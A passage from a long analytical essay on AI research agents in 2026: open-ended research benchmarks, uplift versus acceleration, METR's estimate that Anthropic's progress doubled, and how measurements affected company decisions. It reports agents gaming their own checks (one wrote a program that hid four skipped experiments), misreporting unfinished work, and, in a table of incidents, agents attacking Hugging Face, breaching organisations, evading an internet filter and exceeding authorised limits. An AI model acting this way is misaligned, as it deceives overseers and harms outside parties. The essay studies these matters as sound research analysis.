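Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found that in 58 of them the agent accepted the results of its own checks too readily. In one case, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments off its schedule, then wrote a program that compared the finished work with that same schedule, so the program reported that nothing was missing. In 34 submissions, the agent identified a requirement it had missed and wrote the paper anyway. Agents had no time limit and were restarted up to five times if they judged their work unfinished, yet they took only about 14 hours per paper on average.

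The score of zero exaggerates the failure, because a submission has to satisfy every item on a long list. An agent with an independent 95% chance of satisfying each of 20 items would satisfy all of them only 36% of the time. Some items concern paperwork, such as a dated plan or a separate training log for each run. Inadequate files or records affected 128 submissions, but only 83 missed the scientist's research targets. If satisfying 90% of the success conditions were enough, GPT-6 Astra would have met the scientist's standard on 4 of the 15 problems.

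GPT-6 Astra, the language model that got the highest score, also did the marking. It marked every submission four times, which reduces random errors but wouldn't remove any preference it has for its own way of working. The benchmark mainly covers physics, chemistry and quantum computing, with only three problems in machine learning. Nobody has solved the problems, so we don't know how often a good human team would succeed.

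### Present agents and the next ones

Together, the three studies are strong evidence that the agents of mid-2026 couldn't be trusted with a research project. Their methods have different weaknesses, so the same mistake is unlikely to explain all the results. A high score on a set task didn't imply success at open-ended research.

All three studies still gave the agents a lot of help. Kirgis and colleagues supplied the question, Epoch supplied the goal, and Lee and colleagues supplied a direction that an expert thought worth pursuing. None tested whether an agent can choose a good problem, which sceptics consider one of the main abilities that set tasks don't test.

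It is much harder to say whether the next models will fail in the same way. Partial scores on the open problems have risen quickly from one model to the next:

| Model | Honesty conditions met | Other conditions met | Papers that met at least 90% of the success conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 67% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 3 of 15 |
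| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 4 of 15 |

This roughly fits the expectation that gains on set tasks carry over to open-ended research, since the same models also improved on set tasks. However, an agent can meet many of the conditions by following instructions more carefully, so the table would look much the same if newer models had become more thorough but no better at judging which experiments matter.

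Developers might also train judgement directly. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their AI reviewers rejected the bad papers, so similar reviewers could perhaps flag poor research by a model in training. But both papers deserved rejection, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. An easy test would be to give the same reviewers the human authors' papers and see whether they accept them.

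Some researchers are trying to train agents on work that is hard to score. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), from the company Inherent Laboratories, turns 100 published papers into 310 tasks. In each task, a figure is removed from a paper and the agent has to run the experiments to recreate it. An AI judge then compares the result with the original. This gives the agent practice at planning experiments, but only ones that someone has already shown to be worth doing.

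*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Tang, 2026) goes further and has a model evaluate its own work. The model tries different ways of dividing a task among copies of itself, judges which worked best, and trains on the records. After two rounds, its performance per unit of text produced was 1.2 to 1.6 times as high on four open-ended benchmarks. This gain in efficiency doesn't show that the model can recognise a bad research direction. If it can't, training on its own judgements could reinforce its mistakes.

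OpenAI researchers give mixed accounts of how much agents contribute to research ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), researchers who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers at the same stage said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Others complained that agents lack research taste, while one had "no confidence" that people would stay ahead for long.

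The newest models also remain unreliable outside benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, includes a November test of six models on real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's work differs from training frontier models, but the result shows that even the top score on the index doesn't guarantee acceptable work.

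The evidence supports the sceptics about present agents but doesn't settle whether research judgement will improve with benchmark scores in the longer term. The table above gives some support for expecting that it will, but no study has yet shown better scores on set tasks leading to a research paper that independent experts would accept.

### A study that could settle the argument

A decisive study would give the same unpublished questions to several generations of models. It would need many more than two questions, because a model that failed both could still have a true success rate as high as 78%. If it failed all of 30 questions, its true rate would probably be below 10%. Human researchers would attempt some of the questions with the same time and money, to show what counts as a good result.

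The graders shouldn't know which papers are by AI. Agents' prose tends to be recognizable, so an editor would first have to rewrite every paper in the same style. The original authors could check the science, and other experts with no method to defend could grade the papers.

The study would then compare these grades with the models' scores on set tasks. Comparing models released at about the same time would be more informative than showing that both measures rise over time, because newer models are better at almost everything. If the model with the higher MLE-bench or RE-Bench score usually writes the better paper, the benchmark predicts something about open-ended research. Both sides could also commit to a forecast of the next model's grades before anyone tests it.

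At $3,000 per attempt, testing five models on thirty questions would cost $450,000 for model use, plus the cost of GPUs, human participants and graders. This is expensive for a university but cheap for a large AI company, which also has many finished projects that it hasn't published. Using those projects would address another of Kirgis and colleagues' doubts, which is whether conference papers resemble the research that matters most to AI companies. An outside evaluator would have to choose the projects, because the company could otherwise pick ones that suit it.

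The study would need another part to test whether agents can choose questions. Agents and people would each propose projects for a fixed budget, and a third group would carry out projects picked at random from both lists, without knowing who had proposed each one. This would take months, because good questions often look bad until someone has done the work.

### What to infer from a high score

If a model scores high on set tasks, a developer's safety staff should conclude that they need a harder test. Shadow evaluations could be that test, since a model that can't answer one question from a conference paper in six days is unlikely to replace an entire research staff. But a model that fails could still meet Anthropic's threshold for speed.

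An outside evaluator should respond to a high score by asking for a different kind of evidence, such as what happened when the company's staff gave whole projects to agents, including the projects they abandoned.

Policymakers can reasonably conclude from a high score that a company's agents can do much of the engineering in AI research, but not that the company no longer needs its researchers. Partial automation may already matter, so policymakers shouldn't wait for an agent to pass a shadow evaluation before they ask for reports on automation.

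A forecaster who extends a trend in scores needs to add time for the models' judgement to catch up, and nobody has good data on how much. The gap could close with one new training method or last for years, so the forecaster should widen the range of dates as well as move its midpoint later. The success rates on short research tasks that OpenAI reports for its own staff are closer to real work than benchmark scores are, but they don't settle this question either, because people still choose the tasks.

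Agent builders can trust a high score as a sign that an agent's design searches well when it gets quick feedback. If they want to sell the agent for research, they should also test whether it uses its whole budget, returns to ideas it dropped too early, and reports its failures.

Safety researchers can hand agents problems that have good benchmarks, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner did. For more open-ended problems, they should check an agent's paper against its code and logs before believing it. In the October benchmark, more than four in five of the agents' papers failed such a check.

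## Does ability at research tasks make AI progress faster?

Nobody should trust a mid-2026 agent with a whole research project, but such an agent can still speed up the people running one. It makes AI progress faster only if staff use it in their work, it helps them get more done, and the extra output makes the company's models improve faster.

An AI agent can be good at a research task without making AI progress faster. For example, engineers may not use an agent that writes very fast GPU programs because it costs too much, because the company's code is messier than a benchmark's, or because few of the company's programs still need speeding up. If they do use it, checking its work may take up the time it saves. Even if they get twice as much done, the models may improve no faster, because experiments still have to wait for the same machines.

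Uplift is how much more people get done with AI, and acceleration is the present rate of AI progress divided by an earlier rate. People who argue about whether AI's ability at research tasks makes AI progress faster often confuse the two. A company can have a large uplift and little acceleration, and it can accelerate for reasons other than using AI, such as a better training method.

### When only part of the work gets faster

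Suppose AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest alone. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − s and the faster part now takes s / k. So:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

With s = 0.5 and k = 12, the speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.042), or 1.85. The whole job still takes more than half as long as before, even though half of it goes twelve times as fast. The table gives the speed-up for other values of s and k.

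| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | 12 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.85 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 7.74 | 20 |

Once AI does half the work twelve times as fast, making it faster still at that half adds little to the overall speed-up. Extending the same help to 80% of the work roughly doubles the overall speed-up. A research benchmark mostly measures how good agents are at the parts they can already do, so a rising score may be weak evidence about the share of the work they can do, which matters more.

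Amdahl's law is a formula computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* applies it to the AI 2027 scenario and predicts that progress will take substantially longer than in the scenario.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, that the unassisted work takes as long as it used to, and that people keep doing the same mix of work to the same standard. None of these assumptions holds in research. If checking the AI's work adds a tenth of the original time, the speed-up in the example falls from 1.85 to 1.56. If a researcher used to write the next program while an experiment ran overnight, writing it faster might not shorten the project at all.

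Automation can speed up research by more than the formula predicts if it also changes the mix of work. A researcher who used to think for a week about which of five experiments to run can now have an agent write the code for all five. The formula doesn't account for replacing slow work with fast work in this way, so its maximum speedup of 2 for a half-automated job isn't a strict limit.

It's also easy to measure s wrongly, because s is the share of time the work took before AI. In the example, the half that AI speeds up takes only 8% of people's time afterwards, so a company that estimated s from today's timesheets would badly underestimate how much AI had helped.

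### What trials of programmers found

A trial can measure uplift directly by randomly choosing which tasks a programmer may use AI for. METR's 2025 trial did this with experienced open-source developers. AI made them about 20% slower on average, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The models are long out of date, so the slowdown no longer applies, but the trial still shows that developers can misjudge how AI affects their speed.

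METR repeated the trial with newer models. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, presents data suggesting that AI now speeds developers up materially. However, METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable.

Besides the programmers who stayed out of the study, some who took part held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. This can lower the measured uplift. Suppose ten tasks each take four hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't change the other five. The true uplift is 40 hours divided by 30, or 1.33. If the programmers hold back three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured uplift is 28 hours divided by 24, or 1.17.

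Developers also run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up their work. Three tasks that take an hour each by hand might take two hours each with agents, but a developer who runs all three at once finishes in two hours instead of three. A study that timed each task separately would report that AI had doubled the time needed.

METR is looking at alternatives, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. This avoids the recruitment problem, but it requires estimating how long the same work would have taken without AI, and the 2025 trial gives reason to doubt such estimates.

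### Why researchers overrate their own speed-up

In October 2026, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, on average, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The answers came from informal Slack polls. METR regarded them as very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the gain for the whole company.

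People who answer such a question have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI, and few of them still work without it. They also tend to think of the tasks where AI helped most, so they report k, the speed-up on those tasks, instead of the overall speed-up. If the Anthropic staff's answer of 12 described only the half of their work that AI does best, their overall speed-up would be 1.85.

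The time AI saves on the tasks people do now overstates the value it adds, because some of these are what Tom Cunningham calls "Cadillac tasks", which nobody would have done by hand. Suppose a researcher asks an agent for an elaborate interactive chart, which takes her one hour instead of 20. Without AI, she would have spent an hour on a plain chart, so she gains only the difference in usefulness between the two charts.

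Surveys can still be useful if staff answer the same question in the same way every few months. A steep rise is then probably informative, even if the estimates themselves are wrong. But the rise from about 6 to about 12 is hard to interpret, because people who now give agents bigger jobs are comparing against a more distant memory of doing such jobs themselves.

### What company records add

Company records offer evidence that doesn't depend on memory. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but warned that this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

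Kwa tried to work out how much more research the extra code represents. In his simplest model, researchers used to spend half their time coding, and code and other work contribute equally:

research output = √(code × other work)

If code rises eightfold and other work doesn't change, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83. This is more than the factor of 2 that Amdahl's law would allow, because extra code can partly substitute for other work. If every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, people could do at most twice as much research even if coding took no time, so code output could not have more than doubled. Anthropic's figure therefore means either that researchers have changed how they work or that much of the new code is worth little.

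Both are probably true. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for the tasks they completed. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long for the same job, a rough central estimate, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift to 2.1. Useless code would lower the uplift further. Some of Kwa's colleagues think he drew too much from a single number, and the calculation supports their view, since two ordinary corrections are enough to bring the uplift below 2.

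OpenAI's figures for the share of research tasks that its agents complete without help come closer to measuring ability at real work. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, that share rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

The share completed isn't the time saved. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and it takes 15 minutes to instruct an agent and check the result. If the agent fails, the person does the work from scratch. Then:

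average time at 23% success = 0.25 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.56 hours (1.17 times as fast)

average time at 46% success = 0.25 + 0.54 × 3 = 1.87 hours (1.60 times as fast)

If instructing the agent and checking its work takes an hour, the March agent makes the person slower and the October agent makes them 1.15 times as fast. OpenAI's figures are compatible with all of these outcomes. They also come from tasks that its staff chose to give to agents, so they don't measure what share of the company's research such tasks make up.

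Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to answer that last question. It sorts the company's AI R&D work by how far Claude has taken it over. At the fourth level, AL4, Claude leads the work and people supervise. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make these ratings. A Claude model judging whether Claude led a piece of work could consistently overstate Claude's role, and nobody outside the company has published a check. But that bias would have to have grown a great deal since February to explain the whole rise, so the ratings are better evidence that Claude's role has grown than of how large it is.

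The 26% also does not translate directly into a speed-up. If Claude took over 26% of the old workload and did it instantly, the formula would give a speed-up of 1 / 0.74, or 1.35. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because some of what Claude leads may be low-effort projects that nobody would otherwise have started.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

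All of this evidence concerns the first two steps, whether ability leads to use and whether use leads to uplift. In October 2026, METR instead assessed the final outcome, whether Anthropic's models were improving faster. How productive the staff feel matters little if the models aren't improving faster.

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Because of Anthropic's redactions, the main public evidence is one chart of benchmark scores over time.

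The scores on the chart come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. No benchmark lasts long enough to compare a model of 2023 with one of 2026, because the old tests become too easy and the new ones were once impossible. The index gets round this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

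When a model's ability equals a test's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on the same scale, as long as other models took tests in common with each of them. According to notes on the *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The internal and public results overlap little, so scores on the two indices aren't directly comparable.

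To detect acceleration, METR compared how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year after the break / points gained per year before it

METR estimated that benchmark progress was 1.9 times as fast after the break in the trend as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The recent trend is about 29 points a year, according to dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, which implies about 15 points a year before the break. Scripps News quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

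The confidence interval covers random variation in the scores but not the choice of method, which matters a lot. dprkay had a Claude model fit the same chart with a jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared and a steeper line afterward. This also fits quite well, and the later slope is only 1.63 times the earlier one.

| Data and method | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, including unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
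| METR's alternative ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| dprkay's jump followed by a steeper slope | 1.63 |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |

Every row shows some acceleration, but the lowest of METR's alternatives shows almost none. METR's overall estimate is that progress is now about 2 times as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. Its range of 1.3 to 3 is rightly wider than the statistical interval at both ends.

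The drop to 1.4 when all developers are included is the most awkward result. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores misleading. Only the first explanation would weaken METR's conclusion, and the public data aren't enough to tell which is right.

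The choice of benchmarks may also explain part of the difference between Anthropic's index and Epoch's. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, couldn't get a clear account of it, but his best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch's depends more on mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's index more closely because coding matters more for automating AI research. That is sensible, but a company that trains its models heavily on coding will also appear to progress faster on an index with many coding tasks.

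METR listed reasons to doubt its estimate, and *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's summary, gives the full list. METR may have overestimated the acceleration if it gave too little weight to causes other than AI, to the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers, or to reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may have underestimated the acceleration if it gave too little weight to signs that some growth rates have recently risen again, to the automation of further research tasks, or to evidence that the index has at times grown more slowly than models' real-world effects.

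The METR staff who did the work also disagreed among themselves, though most settled on a doubling. They had expected less, because progress usually gets harder and depends on computing power, and that lower expectation counts slightly in favour of the result. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

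A doubling of Anthropic's pace doesn't show that AI caused it. Anthropic's training runs kept growing, but not faster than before. METR is confident that computing power isn't the explanation, but it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration can be read in two ways. If the pace has doubled and the causes add, AI alone would multiply the pace by 1.8. If the causes multiply, as they might when better tools and more staff each speed up the same work, the factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The AI Futures Project used 1.7. These differences are small compared with METR's range for the total acceleration.

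The public argument for attributing the acceleration to AI relies partly on ruling out other causes. Rodriguez writes that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it has lasted this long.

The faster progress that follows a breakthrough might last. A November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the blogger nostalgebraist opened in 2024, points out that the rate of improvement in OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in mid-to-late 2024. That was when reasoning models appeared, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that speed-up, because agents weren't good enough. OpenAI's scores kept rising at the faster rate. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until a year later.

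So each company sped up once, by about the same factor. If coding agents had doubled the pace of research on top of the gain from reasoning models, the best scores across the industry should be rising at four times the original rate, but nostalgebraist finds nothing like that. Perhaps Anthropic made the same improvement to its training later.

This is the best objection to METR's attribution to appear since the assessment. It accounts for the late start, fits METR's worry that Anthropic's earlier growth was unusually slow, and explains why the acceleration looks smaller when the data include every developer. Epoch AI also links the industry's 2024 acceleration to the release of reasoning models. But the objection depends on sparse data. In Epoch AI's table, Claude 3 Opus scores 126.5, with a range of roughly 122 to 129, and the date of a slope change fitted to a few such points could easily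 be off by months. The objection also can't address the evidence that Anthropic redacted, which METR says informed its view of the causes.

The evidence on uplift offers a rough check. Greenblatt has suggested a rule for how much faster AI progress gets when researchers work faster but share the same computers:

acceleration = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power is no greater than it would have been anyway, the second term is 1. Kwa's uplift of 2.83 then gives an acceleration of 1.77, and the corrected uplift of 2.1 gives 1.5. Both are near METR's estimate of what AI contributes. The uplift of 12 that Anthropic staff reported would give 3.9, well above the top of METR's range, which is another reason to think the staff overestimated. But the rule conflicts with Anthropic's argument in April that making its people four times as productive would not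 double the pace, because it turns a fourfold uplift into an acceleration of 2.14.

The agreement between Kwa and METR is mildly encouraging, because one started from lines of code and the other from benchmark scores. But it isn't strong support, because the exponents are guesses and code merged in spring might not affect a model's scores until autumn.

More scores should help distinguish between the explanations. If a late change in training is responsible, Anthropic's line should stay roughly straight at its new slope. If AI is doing more of the research every month, the line should keep getting steeper. METR mentions signs of a recent further rise, which would favour the AI explanation, but the public can't see how strong those signs are.

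### Whether the speed-up will feed itself

If AI doubles the speed of AI progress, this could be a one-time gain or the start of recursive self-improvement. Better models speed up research, but each improvement may take more research than the last, because researchers find the easy ones first. The outcome depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose that one generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and that each generation makes research 1.3 times as fast. If each new generation also needs 1.1 times as much research as the last, the next two take 10.2 and 8.6 months, and the gaps keep shrinking. If each needs 1.5 times as much, the next two take 13.8 and 16 months. AI speeds up research equally in both cases, so a measurement of how much it does so can't tell them apart. (All these numbers are invented.)

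METR looked for obstacles that would slow Anthropic down over the next 12 months, including limits on new methods, data and computing power for training and experiments, and found no evidence of a serious one. It said that it isn't confident in this conclusion and that its view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information. Training time is an obvious possible obstacle. If a year of development includes a three-month training run, speeding up only the other nine months can make the cycle at most four times as fast. More efficient training methods might shorten the run and raise that limit.

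Naam doubts that the feedback is strong, because he sees little sign of it in companies' records of real work. In September he asked where the intelligence explosion was, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His November comparison of OpenAI's 80% horizon with the benchmark trend also supports his doubt. His argument is reasonable, since some of the effect should show up in the company's own work if each model were making the next one arrive much sooner.

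The figures OpenAI published in October show that success on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March, so "flat" is too strong a word for them. Naam's measure requires higher reliability and covers a shorter period, so it doesn't contradict those figures. But he uses little or no data from Anthropic, which METR's evidence covers, because he thinks the company hasn't released records as detailed as OpenAI's. The two companies could be in different positions, or Anthropic's scores could be rising faster than its models' usefulness. Comparable records from Anthropic would do much to settle which.

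METR's assessment leaves that second possibility open, since the doubling it describes concerns well-specified tasks. Epoch AI likewise warns that the acceleration of 2024 may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues followed up with tests of public models, including some tests that required judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

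Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who also worked on the shadow evaluations, told reporters he wasn't surprised. The Indian Express reports that people still control the research at Anthropic and use its models mainly as assistants, with some signs that the models will soon contribute more by themselves. But weak judgement limits the speed-up only to the extent that judgement takes up time. If choosing what to work on used to take a tenth of researchers' time and never gets faster, then by Amdahl's law, speeding up everything else could make research up to ten times as fast, far more than any speed-up METR measured.

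## Have the measurements changed decisions?

A measurement causes a decision if a different result would have led to a different choice. Often it only gives a company or a politician a reason for something they were going to do anyway. Outsiders rarely see the discussions that would show which happened, but they can look at the order of events and at what else was happening at the time.

### Sabotage reports

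Anthropic's decision to publish sabotage reports is probably the best example of a decision caused by a research evaluation. In November 2025, when tests could no longer clearly show that Claude Opus 4.5 was below the threshold then in force, the company promised a sabotage report for every clearly more capable model. METR (2026) reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February, and thought it generally presented its evidence clearly.

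METR's list of its reviews includes Anthropic's pilot sabotage report from summer 2025, which METR assessed in October, a month before Opus 4.5 came out. Anthropic would therefore probably have written more of these reports whatever the tests had found. But because the tests were inconclusive, the company promised reports even for models that might not have crossed the threshold. It would have had much less reason to make that promise if Opus 4.5 had clearly failed the tests.

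Anthropic also gave up little by making this decision. Writing a sabotage report takes staff time, but the company didn't promise to hold back a model until the report was finished.

### The pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy with a version that dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, citing poor measurement as one reason. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that the company admitted its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. This makes a pledge to stop at a threshold hard to keep, because it may be unclear when a model has reached it.

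Anthropic's other reasons had little to do with measuring research. Blockchain News reports that Anthropic cited a RAND study, which found that security against the most capable attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Competition was another reason, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

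Better tests would have dealt with only the first of these reasons, so Anthropic would probably have dropped the pledge anyway. They might even have made dropping it harder, because if a test had clearly shown a model past the threshold, the company would have been publicly abandoning its pledge just when it applied. The uncertainty let Anthropic change the pledge before anyone could show that it applied. In this case, uncertain measurements mostly helped to justify a decision that the company had other strong reasons to make.

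Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The objection has force even if Anthropic had good reasons, because a commitment is meant to save people from guessing what the company will later think is reasonable.

### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Under the new policy, Anthropic's main commitment at the AI R&D threshold is to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company describes these goals as "no hard commitments" but accepts that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it.

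Nine months later, Anthropic said in the documents for its share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared successive versions of those documents. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress.

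The policy allows this because it counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it observes. In a system card published one day before the last filing, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, past the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

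The announcement came five days after METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but METR may not have prompted it. Anthropic had warned three days before METR published that it might soon meet the threshold, and METR's figures came from Anthropic's own data. METR's verdict on the July models was also tentative. METR called it plausible that they had crossed the threshold, but added that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic had another reason to make the announcement in November, because investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out something important.

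Anthropic could hardly have made this determination without measuring its own acceleration. It probably would have reached the same conclusion without METR, though perhaps later. Outsiders can't judge whether the determination was right, because Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment, including the forecasts for future models. The filing doesn't identify those models or give the amount of acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

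Under its policy, Anthropic plans to take several measures at this point. In the most distinctive, which it calls "eyes on everything", the company would record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It would also do ambitious security research, and assess its models' alignment by examining their inner workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. It aims to find more jailbreaks through its own testing than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws.

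As of mid-November, Anthropic had not said which of these steps it had taken, only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish more. Zinner checked the company's newsroom and policy page and by 12 November had found no separate announcement of the determination. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the policy, promised on 5 November to describe new safety and security measures within weeks. Rodriguez wants Anthropic to keep its commitments, including making its security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers.

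A list of completed steps wouldn't show that the threshold caused them. Anthropic already monitored the agents it used internally, and in March METR had published the results of its attempts to defeat that monitoring. To show that the threshold mattered, Anthropic would have to point to work it started, expanded or brought forward because of the November determination. A delay in development would be clearer evidence, but the policy doesn't require one when a competitor is close behind, as OpenAI is.

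### Pauses that followed security incidents

AI companies paused some of their work in 2026, but not because of scores on tests of AI research ability. The table lists the main cases. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Reuters describe the company's August pauses, and the Press Trust of India describes its September pause. Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report about the shelved release.

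| Made public in 2026 | What came first | What the company stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August, OpenAI | It could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities | Internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls |
| 18 August, OpenAI | In July its agents had attacked Hugging Face | One kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August |
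| 31 August, Anthropic | In July it disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during tests | Outside cyber evaluations, and for several weeks its riskier training environments |
| Late September, OpenAI | On 20 September an agent in training got round an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot | All other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |
| 28 September, OpenAI | In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do | The planned October release |

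The Associated Press gave a different reason for OpenAI's late September pause, linking it to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites. Both accounts concern agents acting outside their limits. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

The first and last cases show that test results can stop a company within weeks. Those tests measured hacking ability and obedience, so a bad result was direct evidence of danger. A high score on a research test is less direct evidence, because the danger would come later, through faster AI progress.

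OpenAI would almost certainly have paused after the Hugging Face attack even if its models had been poor researchers. It treated progress in automated research quite differently. On 6 September, between two of its pauses, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", an AI system that can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. It presented this as a milestone towards a fully automated researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028.

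### Two calls to slow down

In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. KSL reports that he named recursive self-improvement as the main force behind recent advances and defined it as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". His case therefore relied on the general trend of automated research more than on a particular measurement.

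METR's findings can't have prompted the essay, because METR was still collecting data at the time and didn't publish until November. He probably knew Anthropic's private estimate of its acceleration, though, because he helps to judge the company's Risk Reports. If that estimate had been much lower, he could still have asked for a slowdown because of the security incidents, but his argument that time was short would have been weaker. Six weeks of news about escaping agents had also made the subject hard to avoid.

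Amodei's call had a limited effect on Anthropic's own plans. The company committed to hosting outside evaluators, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October prospectus that the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. He also reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that the founders acknowledged in a letter to investors that safe development might require a slower pace, particularly if AI itself is speeding up progress.

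These positions are consistent if a company can't safely slow down alone. They also mean that no measurement of Anthropic's research, however alarming, would be enough to slow the company down while its competitors carried on.

The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" appealed to governments. Fist and colleagues found stronger evidence for progress towards automated research than for severe risks from it. They cite estimates that AI's abilities in software development and cybersecurity double every few months.

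Measurements can therefore support the letter's description of the trend, but not its conclusion that governments need to control the pace. That conclusion depends on a judgement about danger, which research scores can't provide. Employees who see the work every day might have reached the same view without published figures, and their colleagues' surveys show that many already believed AI was making them several times as productive.

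### What governments did after METR's findings

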